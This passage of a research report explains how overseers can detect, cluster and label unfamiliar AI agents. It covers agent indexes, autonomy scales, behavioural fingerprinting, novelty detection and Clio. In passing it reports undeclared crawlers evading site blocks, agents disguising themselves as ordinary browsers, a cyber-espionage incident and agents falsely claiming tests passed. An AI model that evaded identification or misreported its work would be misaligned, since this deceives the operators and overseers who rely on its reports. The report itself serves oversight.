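# Labelling new types of AI agents with little expert time

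## What is a new type of AI agent, and why is expert time the limit?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, a browser or a computer. For example, a system that opens an airline's website, compares fares and pays for a seat is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about flights is not. Overseers, meaning website operators, companies, safety researchers and regulators, usually need to know what kind of agent they are facing before they can decide whether to admit it, restrict it or test it further.

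Sorting familiar agents is routine, but when an agent is of a kind nobody has yet examined, someone with the right knowledge has to read what it did and decide what it is. New kinds keep appearing. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) documented 67 agents in use at the end of 2024, about half of which had first appeared in the previous six months. In the next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) covered 30 prominent agents, 24 of which came out or gained major new abilities to act during 2024 and 2025. One public directory they consulted listed more than 600 agents.

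### Agents, harnesses, traces and labels

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the language model itself direct the process and its use of tools. A fixed script that files expense claims unaided would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. They also point out that using the term loosely creates a practical problem, because a system that calls a tool, a system that pursues a long objective alone and a system that changes its behaviour with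 experience may all be called agents, although each needs a different kind of evaluation.

The AI model is only one component of an agent. Around it sits the harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a way to act. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, a guide for developers, uses the word in the same broad sense. (Testers also speak of an "evaluation harness", meaning the infrastructure that runs a test, which is something else.)

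A trace is the recorded sequence of one agent's actions in one session. Anthropic, which also calls it a transcript or a trajectory, includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in it. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the session ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its trace by saying it has booked the flight, even if the database contains no reservation. Many overseers see only part of a trace. A website operator, for instance, sees the requests that reach the site but not the reasoning that led to them.

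An agent type is a class of agents that an overseer treats alike. The overseer may define the class by product, model, ability or behaviour. A label is the type or property that a reviewer assigns to a trace, an agent or a cluster (a set of traces that an algorithm has grouped by similarity). A type is novel when the overseer has no label for it and no labelled examples of it. Novelty is relative to the overseer, so an agent that has been on sale for two years can still be novel to a platform when it first appears there.

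Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) observe in *Annotrace* that studies of why agents fail begin with people labelling traces by hand, and that each study builds its own throwaway tool. Monitoring platforms record traces but offer no structured way to label them, and ordinary text-annotation tools don't represent steps or tool calls. Their workbench attaches labels to single steps. Labelling a whole agent is harder, because the reviewer has to infer from a few sessions what the agent does in general.

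### One agent, several types

The type assigned to an agent depends heavily on the chosen scheme. Staufer and colleagues print their full entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, and that entry could justify classifying it as at least four different types.

If each product is its own type, Claude Code is a single type, but someone still has to decide which family it belongs to. Anthropic advertises it as a coding agent. Staufer and colleagues group it with chat applications that have agentic tools, because it can do general work by writing code, and they leave out tools that only help with programming. Grouping agents by underlying model would split Claude Code across several types, because the user can choose any Claude model. Each of those types would also include other companies' products, since almost all of the 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

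Claude Code spans a range of autonomy levels. In planning mode it works much like a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval switched on it plans and takes many steps without asking. Classifying by observed behaviour would divide the product further. The entry lists an AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign under known incidents. A session in which Claude Code repairs a company's test suite and one in which an operator uses it to attack somebody else's network could involve the same product, model and approval setting, and differ only in the actions taken.

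The best of these schemes depends on what the labels are for. A company that learns of a security hole in a product wants to find every session of that product. If the fault lies in a model, the company needs agents grouped by model, because the fault may affect every product that runs on it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts the agents that an organisation builds for its own use into risk tiers. It takes account of autonomy, on the reasoning that more autonomous agents need stricter controls. A website that wants to stop mass copying of its pages mainly needs to know what the visitor does. An overseer should decide what the labels will be used for before paying an expert to assign them.

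Whether an agent counts as a new type also depends on the classification scheme. When Anthropic releases a model and users start running Claude Code on it, the traces come from a new type of agent if the overseer sorts by model, but from an existing type if the overseer sorts by product. If the overseer sorts by behaviour, someone has to examine the traces to find out whether the type is new.

### Dimensions and levels

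Product names go out of date, which is one reason some researchers prefer to describe agents by general properties. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. It ranges from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or system in charge of it) dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it with a matrix that combines the size of an agent's impact with whether its environment is simulated, mediated (where effects reach the world only through people) or physical. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. For other agents, each step up in impact or environment adds one level. For example, constrained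 impact in a physical environment and intermediate impact in a mediated one both score 3. Goal complexity rises from a single goal with a direct path, through goals that the agent must split into many competing subgoals, to goals that the agent generates itself. Generality ranges from one speciality, such as a single game, to all human cognitive tasks.

They then graded four systems, of which the two language models have long since had successors:

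| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade but differ on the other three dimensions. An overseer who sorted by autonomy alone would put a board-game program in the same class as an assistant that controls a browser. Using all four dimensions separates them, but six grades on each dimension allow 1,296 combinations, far too many for anyone to supply with labelled examples. The grades are therefore more useful for describing an agent than for listing types, and the overseer still has to decide which differences matter. Experts also have to judge the grades, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that researchers have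 yet to work out how to measure the dimensions consistently.

Their most useful point for labelling is that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. A developer who adds memory, tools or a reasoning step can shift the profile without changing the base model. They ask when one agent becomes a different agent, but they give no rule and recommend regular reappraisal of each deployment. Casper and colleagues needed a rule for their catalogue and chose a coarse one, giving each named system a single entry that also covers later releases and alternative underlying models. That suits a public reference work, but a platform that has to notice when a new model makes a familiar product behave differently would miss the change if it used the same rule.

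*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) covers only autonomy and defines each level by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs the work, and the agent helps on request. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares planning and execution with the agent. At level 3, the user is a consultant, and the agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences. At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent consults them only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent to a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

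Feng and colleagues show that these levels are a matter of design by describing one imaginary agent at five levels. The model, the tools, the computer and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. By level 4, the agent chooses its own datasets and interrupts the user only for things such as a password, an access key or approval of the report's format. An overseer therefore cannot determine the level from the model's name or the list of tools. Even an agent that can only call a calculator may run all day without supervision, in which case it has high autonomy but very little power to act.

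Reading an agent's code takes little effort, but according to Feng and colleagues it doesn't show how the agent and user interact. To determine an agent's autonomy level, they propose an "assisted evaluation". A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and if it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with more and more user involvement until the agent passes, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. An agent at level 1 takes five rounds, although a tester can save effort by starting from a guess. A poor agent that never asks for anything will fail the first rounds and get a low level, so the test partly measures ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. The method is also only a sketch, without results, but it gives some idea of how much work a well-founded label takes for even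 one property of one agent.

### What careful labelling takes

The 2025 AI Agent Index is a good example of careful labelling by experts. Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to collect 95 candidates, of which 30 passed screening. Each agent had to meet all four criteria for agency, such as being able to make at least three tool calls on its own and choose which tools to use. It also had to have public or commercial importance and be a general-purpose product that people could use without engineering skill. The team fully annotated doubtful candidates before making a final decision, so even those it rejected took up expert time.

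Seven of the authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, covering topics from legal incorporation and memory design to emergency stops and safety testing. Each expert took whole categories of fields and completed them for all 30 agents. This let the experts work on what they knew best, and it made comparisons between agents more reliable. If different people had judged the safety measures of different agents, a difference between agents might have come from the judges. But an expert who sees only some categories may miss a pattern that shows only across categories.

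At least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The annotators found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%) and resolved them by discussion. This low rate came after calibration exercises and several revisions of the written instructions. It is not an error rate, because annotators who consult the same public documents can agree on a false statement. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but they offered substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

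One convention in the instructions is worth copying. "None found" means that the annotators found no public information, and "None" means that they confirmed the absence of the thing. They wrote "None found" in 227 fields. If nobody can find a description of an agent's sandbox (a sealed environment that contains the agent's actions), a reader who sees "None" will conclude that the agent runs unconfined, when the developer may simply have published nothing. In the previous edition, Casper and colleagues entered "None" or "Unknown" wherever information was lacking, which makes the two situations hard to tell apart. People who label traces likewise need separate labels for "the agent did not try to hide its identity" and "the trace does not show whether it tried", or they will gradually start recording unclear cases as cases where the agent did not try.

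The Index also has a limit that more reviewing could not remove. Staufer and colleagues worked from documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and ran no experiments on how the agents behave. Their entries therefore establish what developers disclose, which is enough for some fields, such as price, but not for how an agent behaves on the web. For example, Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, publishes the identifying strings that its software sends to websites. But Cloudflare, which protects websites against unwanted traffic, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic signatures to get around blocks. A label based on the published strings would have been wrong about part of the traffic, even though it matched its source.

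Overseers can seldom rely on agents to identify themselves, either. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifying strings and network addresses, six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only one signs its requests cryptographically. For most agents, the overseer therefore has to read traces, which takes time.

Staufer and colleagues deliberately chose depth over coverage, raising the number of fields per agent from 33 to 45 between the two editions while cutting the number of agents from 67 to 30. The result describes the market as of 31 December 2025 and leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use internally. A platform where unfamiliar agents appear every week cannot work this way.

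### The expert budget

The expert budget is the total expert time available for labelling, counted in hours or in traces read. The example below, including its numbers, is invented to show how tight this budget can be.

A platform records 10,000 traces in a month. Of these, 9,700 come from types of agents that the platform's staff already know. The other 300 come from five new types, which contribute 150, 90, 40, 15 and 5 traces. At the start, the staff do not know how many new types there are or which traces come from them. Their experts have 40 hours. If we assume that reading a trace in full takes 12 minutes, they can read 200 traces.

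Reading every trace would take 2,000 hours, fifty times the budget. If the experts drew their 200 traces at random, they would find about six novel ones on average, and nine times out of ten they would see none of the smallest type. A novelty detector, which flags traces unlike those of every known type, would help. But even a perfect one that picked out exactly the 300 novel traces would leave 60 hours of reading, 20 more than the experts have. They therefore have to use one reading to label several traces, which is safe only if those traces are alike.

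A procedure for labelling new types of agent with little expert time would flag unfamiliar traces, group them, choose which ones the experts read, and apply the experts' verdicts to the rest. No study appears to have tested the whole procedure on new types of AI agent, though one may exist. The nearest results cover single parts of it. *TRACE* (2026) reports a test of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the cases that a person labels next, on a pool of 1,342 agent traces. Choosing the traces the model was least certain about led to a classification score of 0.65 out of 1 after 300 labels, while random choice needed 400. This reduction of a quarter is modest, and the task was to attribute failures to known categories of cause, so the test did not show whether the method finds a type that has no label yet.

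*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) describes a different approach that comes close to solving this problem. The approach is to cluster repeated runs of an agent on one task, ask once which cluster shows the desirable behaviour, and apply that judgement to every run in the cluster. This would save expert time in the way the platform in the example needs. However, the reported experiments took their labels from a benchmark's pass-or-fail ratings and involved no human annotation, so they don't show how often a judgement applied this way would be wrong.

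The evidence for the whole procedure therefore has to come from several fields: agent identification, studies of people and models reviewing transcripts, malware analysis, and general research on annotation. Malware analysis has the most similar problem, because its specialists also have to sort more unfamiliar programs than they can examine. But they study program files, whereas one AI agent can leave quite different traces from one session to the next.

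## How can an overseer tell that an agent belongs to no known type?

The platform in the invented example has to find its 300 novel traces among 10,000 before its experts can label them. An ordinary classifier can't do this. If it was trained on labelled traces of three products, such as Comet, Manus and Claude for Chrome, it will assign every new trace to one of those three. Researchers call this closed-set classification. It works as long as every agent belongs to a known type, but it will give an agent of a new type one of the known labels, with no sign that the label is wrong.

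Open-set recognition lets a classifier label an input "unknown". *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) defines an open-set recogniser as a system that gives each input a probability of belonging to each known class or to a "reject" class. A novelty detector only sorts inputs into known and unknown. Neither learns anything about the inputs it rejects. Jafarzadeh and colleagues, who work on image recognition, treat rejection as one step in a longer cycle. The system stores rejected items until it has enough, groups them, checks the quality of the groups and adds the good ones to its known classes. They want to do this without human labels, whereas an overseer of AI agents would want an expert to say what each group is.

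### Measuring unfamiliarity

A novelty detector scores each trace for unfamiliarity and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score comes from the confidence of an existing closed-set classifier, which usually produces a probability for each known type. If the probabilities for a trace are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the detector treats it as familiar, and if they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the detector flags it. This takes almost no extra work, since the overseer probably has a classifier already. But the probabilities must add up to one across the known types, so the best-fitting type can get a high probability even if it fits poorly. A new agent that enters text ten times faster than any known agent may get a probability of 0.95 for the fastest known type, and the detector would then not flag it.

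An overseer can check whether an agent belongs to a known type by measuring how far its trace lies from known examples. To do this, the overseer turns each trace into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar traces close together. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) applies this method to pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. It trains the embedding so that pull requests by the same coding agent lie close together, then computes each agent's average position. It assigns a new pull request to the agent with the nearest average, or flags it as coming from an unseen agent if it is far from all the averages.

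A density score measures how closely the known traces are packed around a new one. Some agents behave almost identically in every session, while others vary a great deal. A trace that lies a short way from the nearest agent's average is therefore suspicious if that agent is consistent, but ordinary if it is erratic. A density estimate can distinguish the two cases, whereas a single distance cut-off treats them alike. The Gaussian mixture model, one of the methods that Jafarzadeh and colleagues adapt for images, describes the known data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own width, but estimating a cloud's shape takes more examples than estimating its centre.

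None of these scores will detect a new agent that behaves like a known one, because its traces will lie among those of known agents. Jafarzadeh and colleagues cite a suggestion that, for modern image networks, such overlap between new and known items is at least as serious a problem as new items that lie far from everything known.

### F1 and AUROC

Studies of agent identification mostly report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For a given agent type, precision is the share of traces labelled as that type that belong to it, and recall is the share of the type's traces that the classifier labels correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. For example, if a type has 100 traces and a classifier puts its label on 80 traces, 60 of them correctly, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is about 0.67.

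Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. In Ghaleb's data, OpenAI Codex wrote 65% of the agents' pull requests and Claude Code wrote 1.4%. AgenTag's F1 was 0.96 when each agent counted in proportion to its pull requests, but its macro F1 was 0.84. An overseer who cares about rare types should use macro F1.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a detector identifies unknown types, because F1 on known types doesn't measure this. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel trace gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known trace. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, novel traces tend to look more familiar than known ones.

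### Telling known agents apart

Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from studies in which researchers chose both the agents and the tasks. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with three tasks, which were booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They ran seven browsing agents on it about 1,000 times each, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. A script on the pages recorded the browser's fingerprint (settings it reveals, such as screen size and fonts) and the visitor's typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

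Browser fingerprints alone gave an F1 of 0.82 across the seven agents and people, mainly because the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use produced the same fingerprint on a Mac. Behaviour alone gave an F1 above 0.999, and the two together gave a perfect score. None of the agents moved the mouse across the page as people do. Instead, the pointer jumped to the next click. Some agents pasted text into a form, while others pressed keys a few milliseconds apart. Browser Use cleared each text field before filling it, so it produced about twice as many "change" events on the flight form as other agents did.

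Wang and colleagues also compared FP-Agent with Cloudflare's free bot management, with both of its controls for AI bots turned on. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare blocked only Manus and the other six finished their tasks. Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because it identifies itself and is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. This is good evidence that agents that don't identify themselves can be detected by their behaviour. But FP-Agent was trained on labelled sessions of these same seven agents, and the comparison covers only Cloudflare's free service.

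FP-Agent is a closed-set system, and Wang and colleagues say it is not designed to identify unseen agents as distinct types. They think some of the differences between agents and people may carry over to new agents, which seems plausible for a behaviour as widespread as the jumping pointer. A platform might therefore learn that an unfamiliar visitor is an agent, but FP-Agent would still assign it one of its seven existing labels.

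*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system called MARK on 30 people and on 30 runs each of six agent frameworks and three traditional web crawlers (programs that follow links and copy pages). MARK records the timing of requests, the way a visitor sets up an encrypted connection, the headers that accompany each request, and behaviour on the page. Accuracy was 86% with request timing alone, 82% with headers, 77% with connection details, and 100% with either behaviour alone or all four kinds of evidence together. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical connection details and headers, so the classifier never identified Gemini correctly from either of these, but the three differed in how they moved the mouse and pressed keys.

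Kang and colleagues say the 100% figure covers agents, people and crawlers. However, the crawlers never ran the script that records behaviour, so they have no score for behaviour or for the combined evidence. The classifier recognised them almost perfectly using each of the other kinds of evidence.

Several features of the test made the task easier than it would be on an ordinary website. To bring out differences between agents, the pages included deliberately confusing elements, such as two identical forms of which only one worked. Four of the six frameworks skipped the last scenario in every run, and the classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened, so some of what it learned may apply only to this site. All the people used one of the researchers' laptops, so their connection details may partly identify that laptop. Kang and colleagues point out that they used only Chrome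 and browsers based on it, that accuracy may fall as agents change, and that two agents with the same underlying system and decision process would look like one. They did not test the classifier on a later version of an agent or on an agent left out of training.

### When a known agent looks different

The agents in these two studies differed in both harness and model. To isolate the model's effect, *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models through one harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks in four sets, two on Wikipedia and two on Amazon. A script recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes with their times, and the researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as the average gap between clicks.

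Averaged over all 14 models, F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task set, which is about ten times better than guessing. The best-known result, an F1 of 0.96, is for the most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. Scores fell as the number of candidate models grew. On one of the Wikipedia sets, macro F1 was about 0.97 with two candidates and 0.78 with 14. A platform that keeps adding known types can therefore expect its classifier to confuse them more often.

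Changing the harness had a much greater effect. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models through a second harness, Browser Use, which supplies the page's text as well as screenshots. When they trained and tested the classifier on the same harness, macro F1 was about 0.80 to 0.83. When they tested it on the other harness, macro F1 fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, around the level of guessing among six models. Training on traces from both harnesses brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The harness determines which actions are available, and the model's habits show only in how it uses those actions.

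Pooled training therefore works for harnesses that the overseer has already seen, but this result doesn't show that a classifier can recognise a familiar model in a harness it hasn't seen. An overseer who sorts agents by product may count such an agent as a new type, while one who sorts by model would not. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a novelty detector would flag it.

New tasks also lower a classifier's scores. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions scored 0.41 or 0.50 on the other set, compared with 0.75 to 0.79 on its own. When classifiers were moved between Wikipedia and Amazon, scores dropped below 0.30. When Wang and colleagues left one of their three tasks out of training, the F1 for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, although adding the browser fingerprint kept it above 0.93. If a platform introduces a new checkout page, known agents may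 start to look unfamiliar.

Recognising an agent also requires a long enough trace. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained classifiers on full sessions and got an average macro F1 of 0.27 from the first 10 recorded events, 0.56 from the first 50, 0.72 from the first 100 and 0.75 from complete sessions. An event can be as small as a single key press, so an agent that types a long search query can reach 100 quickly, but one that opens a page, clicks twice and leaves will give the overseer very little evidence. For very short traces, it may be better to record "too short to judge" than to force a choice between known and unknown.

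### Agents left out of training

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested novelty detection by leaving out one model at a time. They trained a classifier on the other 13 and checked how well it could separate the left-out model's traces from new traces of those 13. Across all 14 models and four task sets, AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.84, with most models above 0.60. A score of 0.60 is better than chance, but it means that a known trace looks more unfamiliar than a novel one in four out of ten comparisons.

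GPT-5.4 had the highest score. Seed-2.0-Lite had the lowest, with an AUROC below 0.5 on three of the four task sets, although it had been the easiest model to identify when it was among the classifier's known models.

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the two tests measure different things. Closed-set identification depends on how distinct a model is among those in the training data, whereas open-set detection works less well on any model whose behaviour overlaps with that of known ones. A model can be both distinct and overlapping, probably because a classifier learns only the differences it needs. Suppose that Seed-2.0-Lite clicked and scrolled much like another model but always made an unusual pause before its first action. A classifier trained on labelled traces of both would learn to use the pause to separate them easily. Without traces of Seed-2.0-Lite, it might ignore the pause,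 and it would then confidently assign Seed-2.0-Lite's traces to the other model. An AUROC of 0.38 fits this explanation, because the missing model's traces usually looked more familiar to the classifier than those of models it was trained on.

A high F1 on known agents therefore doesn't show that a system will notice new ones. To find out, the overseer has to leave known types out of the detector's training one at a time and see whether it flags them. This is quick, since Lugoloobi and colleagues needed about three seconds to retrain their classifier on all 14 models. The test is slightly optimistic, because the overseer had already managed to notice the types being left out.

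Ghaleb's AgenTag had richer evidence and did somewhat better, reaching an AUROC of 0.84 for coding agents it had not seen. Ghaleb removed signatures, links and product names from the text beforehand, so the result doesn't depend on agents naming themselves. Almost all the information came from agents' descriptions of their changes rather than the code itself. That is encouraging for companies that host software projects, but a shopping site's operator rarely sees an agent write anything longer than a search query.

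*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes LIDAR, a system that identifies the models inside coding agents. Its known set contained 16 models, two from each of eight families. Its developers set the boundary between known and unknown using four other models as practice unknowns, and kept another four for the final test. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to naming known models correctly and rejecting unknown ones, was about 80%. Testing a threshold on practice unknowns is worth copying, because with only known traces an overseer can measure how many of them the threshold would wrongly flag, but not how many new agents it would miss.

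A website can also question its visitors. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) replaces the usual test for robots with multiple-choice questions about preferences. When asked 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue. Ten such questions identified the right model among 25 with an average accuracy of 99%. That is much more accurate than watching clicks, but the figure covers only models that the system already knew. The questions also reveal only the model, and they work only while the agent is present, so a platform can't use them on stored traces.

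All these figures come from agents whose operators made no attempt to disguise them.

### How many of the flags are right

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when novel traces are rare. Suppose the platform in the invented example has a detector that flags 80% of novel traces and 10% of known ones. It will flag 240 of the 300 novel traces and 970 of the 9,700 known traces, so only about 20% of the 1,210 flagged traces will be novel.

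In general, if *p* is the share of traces that are novel, *d* the share of novel traces that the detector catches and *f* the share of known traces that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 3%, there are about 32 known traces for every novel one, so a small change in *f* matters more than a large change in *d*. At 12 minutes per trace, the experts would need 242 hours to read all 1,210 flagged traces, but they have only 40. The table gives results for other invented settings.

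| Novel traces caught | Known traces wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are novel | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 1,210 | 20% | 242 hours |
| 80% | 5% | 725 | 33% | 145 hours |
| 80% | 1% | 337 | 71% | 67 hours |
| 50% | 1% | 247 | 61% | 49 hours |

None of these settings fits the budget, not even the last, which misses half the novel traces. The detector performance assumed in the first row is already optimistic. A detector that catches 80% of novel traces with a 10% false-alarm rate would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.85, slightly higher than Lugoloobi and colleagues obtained for any model they left out.

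The detector is still well worth having. If the experts read 200 traces chosen at random from the 1,210 flagged ones, they would find about 40 novel traces, compared with about six if they chose the 200 from the whole month. But the smallest new type has only five traces, and the experts would miss all of them about half the time.

The calculation also assumes that the 60 missed traces are spread evenly over the five new types, but the result for Seed-2.0-Lite suggests they may not be. A detector could catch nearly all the traces of four types and miss almost all those of the fifth, and its average catch rate would not show this. The overseer would find out only by reading some of the traces that the detector had classified as familiar.

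False alarms are also likely to come in batches. If a known product switches to a new harness, or the platform redesigns a page, hundreds of ordinary sessions may become unfamiliar at once and in the same way. An expert could clear the whole batch by reading two or three of them, if the sessions have already been grouped.

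## How are similar traces grouped before anyone reads them?

Grouping usually takes three steps. A language model or a script reduces each trace to a short description, an embedding model converts the description into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups traces whose vectors are close together. In the invented example, the platform would run its 1,210 flagged traces through these steps. Ideally, the 240 novel traces would end up in different clusters from the 970 false alarms.

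The grouping depends largely on the description, because the later steps can't use anything it leaves out. Suppose a model summarises a trace as "The agent found the cheapest flight to Lisbon and booked it". The embedding will place that trace near other flight bookings, whichever agent made them. A summary that answers the question "How did the agent fill in forms and deal with errors?" could place the same trace near a shopping session by the same agent. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about chatbot conversations, where the choice of question influences which conversations are placed close together.

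Some systems work on single steps instead of whole traces. *Divergent Paths* (2026) embeds each action together with the environment's response and clusters these pairs, so a trace becomes a path from one cluster to the next. *Taxi* (2026) assigns steps to clusters by embeddings or text patterns, without calling a language model, which keeps the cost down. Both produce groups of steps, so an overseer would still have to work out which combinations of steps distinguish a type of agent.

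### k-means and density-based clustering

In k-means, a very common algorithm, the user first chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns every trace to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Nobody knows the right k for a set of unfamiliar agents, so people often try several values and look for an "elbow", the point beyond which extra clusters bring traces only slightly closer to their centres.

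Because k-means assigns every trace to some cluster, a few odd traces may be hidden in a large cluster, or get their own if they lie far enough from everything else. In an example from *Semantic Feature Analysis*, k-means divided 98 outputs of an access-control agent into clusters of 58 and 37 and three clusters of one output each, which the paper treats as negligible. That is reasonable for someone improving one agent on one task, but for an overseer looking for new types of agents, a single odd trace may be the first example of one.

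Density-based algorithms group traces that lie densely together. HDBSCAN, which *Divergent Paths* uses, finds the number of clusters itself and leaves traces in sparse regions unassigned, as "noise". The user sets the smallest group that counts as a cluster, which in *Divergent Paths* is five steps. A minimum of five would be too high for the platform in the invented example. Its smallest new type has five traces, of which the detector would catch four on average, and HDBSCAN would label those four as noise. A lower minimum would keep them but also produce more accidental clusters among the false alarms.

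Tamkin and colleagues tried other algorithms but kept k-means. They found that it worked surprisingly well on conversations, which vary continuously and don't form distinct groups. For agents, the better algorithm probably depends on the classification scheme. Products are distinct, so there may be gaps between their traces, whereas behaviours such as caution or persistence vary by degree.

### Clio

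Clio is Anthropic's system for finding patterns in conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. It first extracts attributes of each conversation, called "facets". A program can count the turns, while a model identifies the language and writes a summary that answers a question such as what task the user wants done. Clio embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means, using thousands of clusters for large collections. Another model then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a description. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy of increasingly broad headings.

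In one published example, a user asks how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Clio files the conversation under technical guidance on language models, then under machine learning, and at the top level under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A conversation about whether things like time and money are metaphysically real falls under the same top-level heading. The hierarchy helps people navigate thousands of clusters, but an expert assigning labels would need to start from the lowest level.

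Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests. Summaries of agent traces may have the same problem, since the traces are often much longer. Reviewers also read 5,904 cluster assignments in 183 clusters. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters of random conversations and 96% of the clusters of conversations that safety software had flagged. On average, about 3% of a cluster's members did not clearly belong to it.

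In a test of the whole system on 19,476 artificial conversations covering 20 known topics, Clio put 94% under the right topic, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set, covering 18 harmful topics, it got 84% right. Tamkin and colleagues supplied the list of topics and Clio only had to assign its clusters to them, so these figures don't measure how well it discovers topics. When Clio wrote its own top-level headings, they compared the results with the true topics by eye and found them mostly sensible, although a large share of the questions about geopolitics were put in a cluster about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

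The estimated cost was $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the summaries, assuming 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per conversation. If the flagged traces in the invented example averaged 50,000 tokens, summarising all 1,210 at the same 2024 prices would cost about $15. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of 40 hours of expert time, so an overseer can afford to repeat the grouping with several different questions.

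Grouping can also reveal patterns that don't show in any single conversation. Clio found a large cluster of requests, from many accounts, for search-engine keywords on one subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they led investigators to a coordinated spam network. Anthropic also ran Clio on sessions in which Claude operated a computer, soon after releasing that ability in October 2024. An overseer facing a new type of agent is in much the same situation. Tamkin and colleagues say this use of Clio helped them refine their safeguards, but they report no accuracy figures for it.

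The Clio paper says that Clio is no use for rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. To protect privacy, the ordinary version discards clusters that come from too few accounts. The version for safety investigations keeps them, but k-means may still group unusual conversations badly.

Similar later work has mostly focused on strengthening privacy protection. *Urania* (2025) replaces Clio's informal safeguards with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one contribution can change the published result. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a design that filters clusters by size, using deliberately inexact counts. It also reports that planted conversations can get past Clio's safeguards and expose part of another user's conversation. Stronger privacy protection is likely to make small groups even harder to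 see, so an overseer looking for a type with five traces would need to work on the unprotected data, under strict access controls.

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model directly group behaviours from real agent traces. They set aside 10,000 sessions of Claude Code and 10,000 of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. A cheap model listed possible bad behaviours with evidence, and a stronger one merged equivalent findings into families. People then selected families that recurred and that a program could locate in a trace. The final catalogue has 28 families, including claims that tests passed when the agent never ran them. This method focuses on behaviour from the start, but selecting for recurrence again excludes one-off cases.

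### When a cluster follows the task

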